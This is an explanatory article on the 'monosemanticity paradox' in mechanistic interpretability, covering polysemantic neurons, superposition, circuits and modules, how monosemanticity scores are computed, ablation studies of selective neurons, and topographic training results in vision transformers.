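# The monosemanticity paradox: organised circuits alongside neurons with mixed meanings

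## What do neurons, features and circuits mean here, and what looks paradoxical?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Training produces this procedure automatically by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs come out right. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the procedure from the weights and the signals that flow through the network. Many neurons, the network's smallest working parts, have several meanings with nothing in common that anyone can find, although early researchers hoped each would have only one. Yet the computation can be orderly, with small parts of the network that do one job and abilities that an experimenter can knock out one at a time. The puzzle is how the computation can be orderly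 when individual neurons have such mixed meanings.

### Neurons, and the directions between them

A *neuron* is one unit in a layer. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a simple function. Often this is the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's *activation*, which might be 3.2 for one photograph and 0 for the next. The activations of all $d$ neurons in a layer make a list of $d$ numbers, which is a point in a $d$-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

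A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a curve here" or "this text is in Korean". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in activation space. Reading off a direction means multiplying each neuron's activation by a fixed coefficient and adding up the products. A single neuron is the special case with coefficient 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others, but a feature may have small coefficients on hundreds of neurons. The stock example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen", so gender behaves like a direction whether or not any single coordinate represents it. In the notation of *Toy Models of Superposition*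 (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a layer that represents several features at once has the activations $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly it is present.

All this is a working assumption that doesn't hold everywhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists cases in which networks represent something in a curved or many-dimensional shape instead of along a line. It also counts something as a feature only if changing it changes the network's behaviour in the matching way, so correlation alone is not enough.

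Single neurons are worth studying, out of all the possible directions, because an activation function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately. This makes the neurons' coordinates special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a *privileged basis*. A word embedding has no such function, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights and get exactly the same model. No coordinate there is more special than any other direction. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

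Some neurons are *monosemantic*, meaning they respond to one coherent feature. The best-studied examples are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues generated images to excite these neurons as much as possible and got curves. When they slowly rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and the hand-built detectors behaved much like the originals.

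A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle property they share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to varied inputs isn't always polysemantic, though. Some InceptionV1 neurons fire for dog heads facing either left or right, which are two cases of one meaning.

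Neurons with one clear meaning may be rare. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an attempt to have the language model GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity, though some may have fallen short because GPT-4 explained the neurons poorly. Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on the criterion, since the same unit can meet one and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that researchers use at least five criteria, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role.

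*Superposition* occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A network can do this by giving the features directions that are almost at right angles. This causes *interference*, in which one active feature slightly shifts the readings of others. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, rewrote the activity of a 512-neuron layer using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

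Superposition is one explanation for the observation that some neurons are polysemantic. The LessWrong post was written because its author kept meeting people who treated the two as the same thing. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and pointed out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it.

### Circuits, modules and the experiments that find them

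A *circuit* is a small part of a network's computation that causes a given behaviour. It can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are features or components and whose edges are the connections between them. In the middle layers of InceptionV1, for example, a car-detecting neuron draws on window features at the top of its patch of the image and wheel features at the bottom. The window, wheel and car features form a circuit, together with the weights between them. Besides neurons, Barez and colleagues count whole layers, learned features and attention heads as nodes. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. So a circuit can be well defined even in a network where no neuron has a clear meaning.

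A *subspace* is a set of directions within activation space. In a layer of two neurons, the diagonal line where both activations are the same is a subspace that involves both neurons equally.

A *module* is a part of the computation that one can disable with little harm to other functions. If deleting a signal from a language model badly damaged its handling of grammar but not of meaning, that signal would be a good candidate for a grammar module. It might be a set of neurons or a subspace. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use a standard of proof from neuroscience called *double dissociation*, in which disabling one part harms function A and spares B, while disabling another harms B and spares A. Both results are needed because, if only the first experiment succeeds, B may simply be a sturdier function that would survive almost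 any damage.

A circuit is different from a module. A network can have a circuit for task A without having a separate module for it, because the parts that carry out A may also carry out task B.

Both kinds of claim rest on experiments that deliberately change activations while the model runs. *Ablation* removes a component's signal, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Either way, ablation is imprecise because it removes all the information a component carries at once. For a component active during the sentence "The Colosseum is in", this information may include the fact that the text is English, that it concerns a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum.

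*Activation patching* is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the model's prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The shift cannot come from the language or sentence type, because both prompts share them.

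The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a model shows the behaviour of interest on one prompt but not on a corrupted version of it. Copying a component's activations from the first run into the second tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying them the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

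### Why anyone expected one neuron, one meaning

Part of the expectation came from brain science. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) traces the early focus on single units to "grandmother cells" and "Jennifer Aniston neurons", nerve cells that supposedly respond to one particular person. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers have found neurons with mixed responses in both biological and artificial networks.

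Another part came from software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, the main writer of *Zoom In*, compares a trained network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, which a reverse engineer has to turn back into something readable. Anyone doing that to ordinary software wants to know what each variable stores. A monosemantic neuron would be like a variable with a sensible name. In the ideal image classifier that Elhage and colleagues describe, one neuron would respond to the colour red, another to a left-facing curve and another to a dog's snout. They concede that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

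Circuits would then take little extra work to read. If one neuron means "wheel" and a neuron in the next layer means "car", a positive weight between them means that wheels are evidence for cars. Olah and colleagues read the curve detectors this way. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a 5-by-5 grid, in which the positive weights trace the curve. Early detectors tuned to the opposite orientation inhibit the later one.

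If each neuron has five meanings, a single weight between two neurons stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one at a time. A chain of four such neurons has 625 possible combinations of meanings. This is why Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for the study of circuits, and why so much later work has tried to get rid of them.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only concerns how hard a network is to read. Whether the network keeps its computations separate is a different question, since it might do so through combinations of neurons that a person inspecting single units would never notice. People have often treated the two questions as one. Saha and colleagues trace the habit to neuroscience, where researchers have long used *selectivity* (how far a unit's response is concentrated on one function) as a stand-in for modularity because it is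 easier to measure. By this standard, a system has modules if its units are selective and has none if they are not. Saha and colleagues argue that the negative conclusion "conflates two distinct claims", because it can be true that the neurons are not selective but false that the computation is not modular.

*Zoom In* already contained a hint of this. Its car detector, built from windows and wheels, is a neuron with one clear meaning at the end of a circuit that is easy to understand. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Anyone scoring that layer one neuron at a time would find neurons that respond to both dogs and cars, although the car feature is still present and usable.

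### The weak form and the strong form

"Monosemanticity paradox" does not appear to be an established term, and no paper seems to define it. The closest result comes from Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), who call their finding a "dissociation" in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. Their term is more careful than "paradox", which is fair only in the sense of a surprise, because the finding involves no contradiction. A monosemanticity score measures neurons one at a time, while a circuit measurement covers what a group of neurons does jointly, so the circuit measurement can change while the score stays the same. In the limiting case given by Saha and colleagues, rotating a layer so that two independent computations each involve every neuron leaves the computations exactly as independent as before.

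The surprise comes in two strengths.

In the weak form, circuit organisation rises while neuron monosemanticity stays flat. Ranka and colleagues report this pattern in image classifiers trained with an extra penalty that pushes neighbouring units to have similar weights. As they strengthened the penalty, the units most active for a class gained causal influence over the prediction, relative to random units, while the neurons' monosemanticity scores barely moved.

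In the strong form of the paradox, neurons become less monosemantic as circuits become more organised. This would be a much odder fact about networks, since it would suggest that a designer who wanted more organised circuits might have to accept neurons with more mixed meanings.

The weak and strong forms need different evidence. The weak form rests partly on a null result, which is only as reliable as the measure used. A flat score is informative if it would have risen had the neurons become cleaner, and if there are enough networks to rule out a modest rise hidden by chance. The strong form needs the score to fall in the same networks whose organisation is rising, with no third factor, such as size, accuracy or length of training, that explains both. Evidence for the weak form is therefore not partial evidence for the strong form. If anything, a flat score counts against the strong form,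 at least in the networks measured.

Saha and colleagues find that language models handle syntax and meaning in separable subspaces, although the same neurons take part in both. A finished network can therefore be organised even though its neurons have mixed roles. But the study is a snapshot, so it cannot show whether neuron scores rise or fall as organisation increases.

The published hints that monosemanticity falls concern training time and model size rather than circuit organisation, even if all three often increase together. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey, reports an earlier observation that monosemantic neurons tend to become polysemantic during training, perhaps because mixing represents information more efficiently. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) argues that larger models are less monosemantic than small ones, and compares the small model to a pupil who memorises answers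 and the large one to an adult who has learned to combine skills. To support the strong form, researchers would have to measure the circuits in the same networks and find that they become more organised as the neurons become more mixed.

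## How is the monosemanticity of a neuron measured, and what does the score miss?

How much we can learn from a flat monosemanticity score depends on the formula used to calculate it. Researchers use several formulas, which can give very different scores for the same neuron.

### Scores from labelled classes

The score behind the weak form of the paradox uses entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something spreads over a set of options. Ranka and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs from 100 classes through their image classifiers and worked out what share $p_c$ of each neuron's activation came from each class $c$. The entropy of these shares is

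$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c .$$

It is zero if all the activation comes from one class, and it reaches its maximum, $H_{\max}=\log 100$, if every class contributes equally. The score turns this into a scale from 0 to 1:

$$M=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}} .$$

A neuron that responds equally to 10 of the 100 classes and to no others has $H=\log 10$, which is half of $\log 100$, so it scores 0.5. The logarithm makes the scale easy to misread. A neuron that responds equally to two classes scores 0.85. The average neuron in Ranka and colleagues' unmodified networks scores 0.234, the same as a neuron that responds equally to 34 classes.

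A simpler score is the share of a neuron's activity that comes from its favourite kind of input. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained small networks on artificial data from $K=25$ clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. For neuron $j$ with activation $h_j$, they divided the average squared activation (the "energy") on its own cluster $c$ by the sum over all clusters:

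$$M_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2\mid c]}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[h_j^2\mid r]} .$$

A neuron that fires equally for everything scores $1/K$, or 0.04 here. Even among neurons whose incoming weights already pointed closely at one cluster, the only ones scored, the average ranged from 0.44 with the GELU activation function to 0.95 with ReGLU. The GELU networks also had the largest proportion of neurons with well-aligned weights, so weights that point at one cluster don't guarantee that the neuron won't fire for others. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) uses a similar score, the response to the strongest feature divided by the sum of the responses to all features. Neurons that score above 0.999 count as monosemantic, a threshold described in the paper as arbitrary.

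Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a third formula from neuroscience, the class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the others. For the neuron with 10 equal classes, the other 99 classes average only $9/99$ of the favourite, so the index is 0.83. The three formulas agree about perfect neurons and diverge quickly after that:

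| Score | 1 class of 100 | 2 classes | 10 classes | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy score (Ranka and colleagues) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Energy share (Abedsoltan and colleagues) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Selectivity index (Morcos and colleagues) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0 |

None of these scores depends on what the classes are. A neuron that responds to ten breeds of dog gets 0.5 on the entropy score, and one that responds to school buses and jellyfish gets 0.85, although the dog neuron more plausibly has one meaning. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) uses more of the data by comparing a neuron's whole range of activations on one labelled concept with its range on another, but this method still requires labels.

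*k-sparse probing* starts from a concept and measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, applied it to 12 language models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of LaTeX code. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), half of them examples of the concept ($y=1$) and half not ($y=0$). They ranked the neurons by the difference in average activation,

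$$a_j=\left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[h_j\mid y=0]\,\right| ,$$

and trained a classifier on the top $k$ neurons alone, with $k$ running from 1 to 64. If the classifier already does well at $k=1$, they take this as a sign of a monosemantic neuron for that concept. By this test, neurons in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, are less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary models.

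Success at $k=1$ shows that a neuron detects the concept, but reveals little about what else it detects. Suppose a neuron fires for closing brackets in LaTeX and also for Korean text. If the tokens without brackets include no Korean, the classifier can be perfect and the neuron will look monosemantic.

### Scores from similarity, clusters and descriptions

One can avoid class labels by comparing the inputs that activate a neuron with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with an encoder, a separate network that turns each image $i$ into a list of numbers $e_i$, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. The score is a weighted average over pairs of images,

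$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\cos(e_i,e_j)}{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}} ,$$

in which a pair has a large weight $w_{ij}$ if both images activate the neuron strongly. Ten breeds of dog should now beat buses and jellyfish. *TopK Language Models* (2025) has a version for text, which takes the tokens that activate a neuron strongly and computes an entropy from the similarities between their embeddings.

The score depends on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that some encoders place all images close together. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. The monosemanticity scores followed the same order, so any difference between a CLIP-based score and a DINOv3-based score is partly due to the encoders.

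Their alternative needs neither labels nor an encoder. It treats a unit as "on" for an image if its activation exceeds its own average in training, and describes each image by the set $B_i$ of units that are on. A unit's score is the average overlap,

$$\frac{|B_i\cap B_j|}{|B_i\cup B_j|} ,$$

between pairs of images that turn it on. Filus and Pokuciński designed this for the learned features of sparse autoencoders. Their reasoning is that images with bird wings usually share beaks and feathers too, whereas images that activate a mixed feature have little else in common. With DINOv3, where the encoder distorts least, the overlap score and the embedding score mostly ranked features alike, with correlations above 0.75 for 16 of 18 autoencoders.

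Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, look for multiple meanings directly, so in their index a high value means a mixed neuron. For each neuron in an image classifier, ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, embedded them with CLIP and sorted them into between two and five clusters. They then computed three quantities:

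- $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are. If a patch has average distance $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other one, it contributes $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$.
- $Q$ measures how well the clusters match the dataset's class labels. It is $2I(y;l)/(H(y)+H(l))$, where $I$ is the information that the labels $y$ and the cluster assignments $l$ share.
- $D$ measures how easy the clusters are to name. It is the average gap in similarity between a cluster's best-matching text description and its second-best.

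Gupta and Kumar compared each quantity with the values it takes on randomised data and rescaled it so that chance level became 0.5. The index is the product of the rescaled values,

$$\text{PSI}=\hat S\cdot\hat Q\cdot\hat D ,$$

which is high only if all three are. It separated neurons in late layers from a random baseline almost perfectly (0.99 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5), and the network's last stage scored higher than the stage before. The clusters also had some causal support. Pasting a patch that matched one of a neuron's clusters into an image raised the neuron's activation more than pasting in various control patches.

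The separation term has a flaw, at least as Gupta and Kumar describe it. To find the chance level of $S$, they rotate all the embeddings at random. But rotation doesn't change the distances between embeddings, and $S$ depends only on those distances. The chance value should therefore equal the real one, apart from randomness in the clustering algorithm, and $\hat S$ should be about 0.5 for every neuron. Differences in score between neurons should then come mainly from $Q$ and $D$. Since $Q$ is higher when clusters match whole classes, and late layers respond to whole objects more than earlier ones do, the rise with depth may not come entirely from neurons having more meanings.

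Other researchers have a language model judge the neuron. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a model that can read images looks at the images that activate a neuron most, labels the neuron monosemantic or polysemantic, and writes a short description. Researchers can test a description by having a second model use it to predict the neuron's activations on new inputs, then measuring how much better the predictions are than an uninformed guess. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) formalises this test but treats a good result as evidence of monosemanticity, not proof. A description such as "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" may predict a neuron's activity very well even though the neuron is polysemantic.

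There is some reason to distrust automatic scores in general. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) proved in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that keeping a sparse autoencoder's features monosemantic can require more active features or make its reconstruction of the input less accurate. Loosening the limits on activity and error should therefore reduce polysemanticity, and a valid score should show this. They tested nine scores on autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma, and none clearly did. On one type of autoencoder, the score based on a language model's descriptions ordered 89% of the relevant pairs incorrectly, compared with 35% for sparse probing and 50% for guessing. However, the proof concerns the best possible autoencoder under each limit, and the trained autoencoders used in the test may fall short of that, which may partly explain the results.

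### Four neurons in two arrangements

Even a score that is right about every neuron can miss how the neurons are organised. Take four equally common classes, A, B, C and D, and four neurons that each respond equally to two of them:

| Neuron | Paired network | Ring network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | B, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D |
| 4 | C, D | D, A |

Every neuron in both networks has entropy $\log 2$ out of a maximum of $\log 4$, so it scores 0.5. Its energy share and selectivity index are also 0.5. No average or histogram of these scores can distinguish the two networks.

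Yet only the paired network has two separate groups. Removing its neurons 1 and 2 wipes out the signal for A and B but leaves C and D untouched, and removing neurons 3 and 4 does the reverse, which is a double dissociation. In the ring network, removing any two neurons weakens the signal for at least three of the four classes. The networks differ in which neurons fire together. Neurons 1 and 2 always fire together in the paired network, but their responses are uncorrelated in the ring network.

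Ranka and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot in their own entropy score, which they call a "marginal statistic".

A network with separate groups can be worse at telling classes apart. The ring network can distinguish all four classes because each activates a different pair of neurons, but the paired network confuses A with B and C with D.

Unlike some other scores, the overlap score of Filus and Pokuciński depends on how the neurons are arranged, because it describes an image by all the units it activates. In the paired network, any two images that activate a neuron activate exactly the same units, so every neuron scores 1. In the ring network, two images of the same class overlap completely and two of different classes share one active neuron out of three, which averages to about 0.67. The score therefore distinguishes the two networks, but it rates the neurons in the paired network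 as perfectly monosemantic even though each responds to two classes.

If every neuron had an entropy score of 1, there would be no ambiguity, because each would belong to a single class and the groups would follow from that. In practice, neurons rarely score that high. In Ranka and colleagues' unmodified networks, only about one in 400 scores above 0.5.

### The choice of concepts and the choice of criterion

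A neuron's score depends on which labels are used. A neuron that detects wheels might fire equally for 10 vehicle classes out of 100. It would score 0.5 over the classes but 1 over a list of object parts. A neuron that detects cat faces and cat legs would look perfect if the labels include a single class for cats, but mixed if they list parts. A stripe detector fires for zebras, tigers and some shirts, so only a list of textures would show that it has one meaning.

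This matters for the weak form of the paradox. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that their 100 classes may be too coarse to reveal monosemantic neurons for textures and parts. A neuron in their study could have become a cleaner wheel detector without its score rising much. There may also be no single neuron for a concept like wheels, whichever classes are used. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found in three models that combinations of units matched concepts much better than the best single unit did.

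Measures also differ in which of a neuron's activations they count. The polysemanticity index uses only the 50 patches that activate a neuron most strongly, whereas the entropy score uses its activity on every image. A neuron that responds to one concept when it fires strongly and to several when it fires weakly would look monosemantic on the index but not on the entropy score. *Learning from Emergence* points out that researchers have not agreed how far a neuron's activation must be from its average for the neuron to count as "activated".

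*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* traces the problem to the meaning of the word itself. It finds five criteria in use: a neuron has coherent inputs, has a short description, plays a single causal role, reliably detects a particular concept, or cannot be split into smaller components.

The paper argues that researchers disagree partly because these criteria serve different purposes. Some provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, and others identify what makes a unit easy for people to understand. The paper holds that monosemanticity itself consists in meeting only two conditions. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

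None of the scores above measures either condition. The entropy score, the energy share and the similarity scores test whether the inputs are coherent, and k-sparse probing tests detection. The polysemanticity index tests for splits among the images that excite a neuron, not in the computation that uses it. Testing the constitutive conditions would require intervening on the network and already having some account of its variables.

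The phrase "chosen level of detail" also leaves a lot undecided. A neuron that fires for dog heads facing left or right stands for one variable if the explanation is about dogs, and perhaps for two if it is about pose. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, doubts that anyone can state precisely the assumption that each feature has a single meaning. The two-condition definition seems to handle this as well as it can, by making the level of detail explicit. But if the definition is right, a flat entropy score can't establish that monosemanticity stayed flat, so the weak form of the paradox is strictly a claim about the score.

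### Whether selective neurons matter: the studies of 2018 to 2020

Researchers had earlier disputed whether networks need selective neurons at all. Morcos and colleagues computed the selectivity index for each neuron, then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images rose. If the network relied most on selective neurons, removing them should have raised the error most. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to raise the error less. The early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. Batch normalisation, a standard training technique that rescales activations, made neurons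 less selective and the network more robust to losing them.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that methods that rely on studying them might be misleading. They added that they had tested selectivity only for classes, so the result might not apply to neurons selective for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging across classes had hidden the damage. They repeated the ablations on networks trained to recognise objects or places, and recorded the accuracy for each class as well as overall. One neuron in a place classifier responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average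 by only about 0.06 points. Removing a neuron for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes will always turn up some large drops by luck. As a control, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in activation space, which did less concentrated damage than removing single neurons. A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its overall importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a good guide to the largest loss that removing it caused on any one class. The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different kinds of importance. For anyone looking for separable functions, the damage to particular classes is more relevant.

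Ablation has a limit that neither study could escape. It removes a neuron from a network that learned to rely on it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. It can also miss an important property if several neurons duplicate it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added the average selectivity index $\mu_{SI}$ to the quantity that training minimises,

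$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI} ,$$

so that a negative $\alpha$ discouraged selectivity and a positive one encouraged it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

Discouraging selectivity raised one network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, from 51.57% to 53.60%, as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. On CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at the strongest setting.

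Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the networks had kept their selectivity but moved it into combinations of neurons, which the penalty did not target. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that these were always more selective than the individual neurons. But the selectivity of the combinations also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. So the penalty seems to have suppressed selectivity across most of the network and not just hidden it. They measured accuracy but did not test whether the network's functions had become more or less separable, so their results show that a network can do without selective neurons but leave open whether it can do without modules.

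*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments from 2018 in which the results of removing one neuron at a time agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, but removing many together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Redundancy among neurons would explain the difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some neurons mattered for most classes, some for a few, and some didn't matter at all.

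*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective neurons appear in the first passes through the training data and then persist as a kind of leftover from that period. Removing them does less damage later in training, which fits the weak effects of ablation in finished networks. Suppressing selectivity early on also impaired learning, which is hard to reconcile with Leavitt and Morcos, who mostly discouraged selectivity from the start and still got good accuracy.

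Single neurons play a larger role in more recent models, at least when measured by their effect on a whole task. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) identified the 1% of neurons most critical to each of four tasks in two models that handle both images and text. Most of these neurons were specific to one task, and a small subset carried a disproportionate share of the computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, says it is unsettled whether designers should want monosemantic neurons. *Learning from Emergence* reports that reducing monosemanticity improves performance, while *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) finds that monosemanticity and model capacity increase together.

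## Can training concentrate circuits without making neurons more monosemantic?

In the brain's visual areas, nearby cells tend to respond to similar things, and some patches of cortex respond mainly to faces or to scenes. The units in a layer of an artificial network have no such arrangement, and shuffling them along with their weights would not change the network's behaviour. Topographic training gives each unit a position on an imaginary sheet and rewards the network when neighbouring units are alike. Ranka and colleagues' study of networks trained this way is the main evidence for the weak form of the paradox, because it measured causal influence and neuron scores in the same networks.

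### A penalty on differences between neighbours

Their method comes from Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, who wanted image and language models with a brain-like layout that still performed well. They place a layer's units on a rectangular grid. Each input $i$ to the layer then has a map $C_i$, which gives the weight from that input to every unit on the grid. They blur the map by shrinking it threefold in each direction and enlarging it again, which produces $C_i'$, and add this term to the quantity that training minimises:

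$$-\operatorname{mean}_i\,\cos(C_i,\,C_i').$$

The cosine compares the patterns of the two maps and ignores their overall size. It is close to 1 if blurring barely changes the pattern, which happens when neighbouring units have similar weights. A factor $\tau$ multiplying the term sets how much it counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

In an image classifier trained this way, units that preferred faces formed patches that largely overlapped with those for bodies and were separate from those for scenes, as in the human brain. Deb and colleagues also found that the effective dimensionality of the networks' activity fell as the layout became smoother. This measure is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main direction of activity. It equals $m$ if the activity varies equally along $m$ directions and not at all along the others. It had no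 significant correlation with accuracy, so the layout itself seems to be responsible for the fall.

Ranka and colleagues present their penalty as the same one (and credit it to different authors), but it has another formula:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification error, $w_i$ is the list of weights into unit $i$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. Shrinking all the weights would reduce this penalty, but not the TopoNets version. The weights don't seem to have shrunk in this way, since the typical weight was 27% larger under the strongest penalty than without one.

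They trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to pass information between them. In each of its 12 blocks, the penalty acted on the layer that outputs the result of attention, whose 384 units sat on a 16-by-24 grid. The training data, ImageNet-100, has about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. At each of three penalty strengths ($\alpha=0$, 0.1 and 1), they trained three networks from different random starting points, or seeds, for a total of nine networks.

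### Causal influence rose and the neuron score stayed flat

The circuit measurement was a form of activation patching. For each network and each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied those units' activations from an image of the class into the network's run on an image of another class, and recorded how far the class's logit (the raw score behind the prediction) moved in either direction. They then divided this shift by the shift from patching 16 random units, so a ratio of 1 means the class's top units have no more influence than random ones.

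| Penalty $\alpha$ | Patching ratio | Neuron score | Distance between the 16 units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 ± 0.42 | 0.234 | 10.60 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 ± 0.93 | 0.235 | 10.53 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 ± 1.24 | 0.236 | 9.95 | 59.6% |

The ratio rose by 66% from no penalty to the strongest penalty. The neuron entropy score described earlier went from 0.234 to 0.236.

Results varied little across seeds, so chance is unlikely to have masked a large improvement in the score. Based on this variation, a 95% interval for the change is about −0.002 to 0.006. Even an increase of 0.006 would only take the average neuron from the equivalent of 34 equally favoured classes to 33. The share of neurons scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, but that is only a change from one neuron to three out of 384.

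The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but the weaker penalty raised the ratio to 2.27 with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the ratio did not rise simply because the networks got worse.

All this supports the weak form of the paradox only, since the neuron score rose if it moved at all.

The effect was much weaker in a smaller model, TinyViT, which has four layers of 128 units. Its ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.12 at $\alpha=1$. At the strongest setting its weights more than tripled in size, so Ranka and colleagues also tried $\alpha=0.38$, which they calculated would put TinyViT under about the same pressure as the larger model, and got a ratio of 1.11. They suggest that four layers may be too few for such circuits to form, but TinyViT also differs from ViT-S in width, accuracy and length of training. With one seed per setting,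 differences this small could easily be due to chance.

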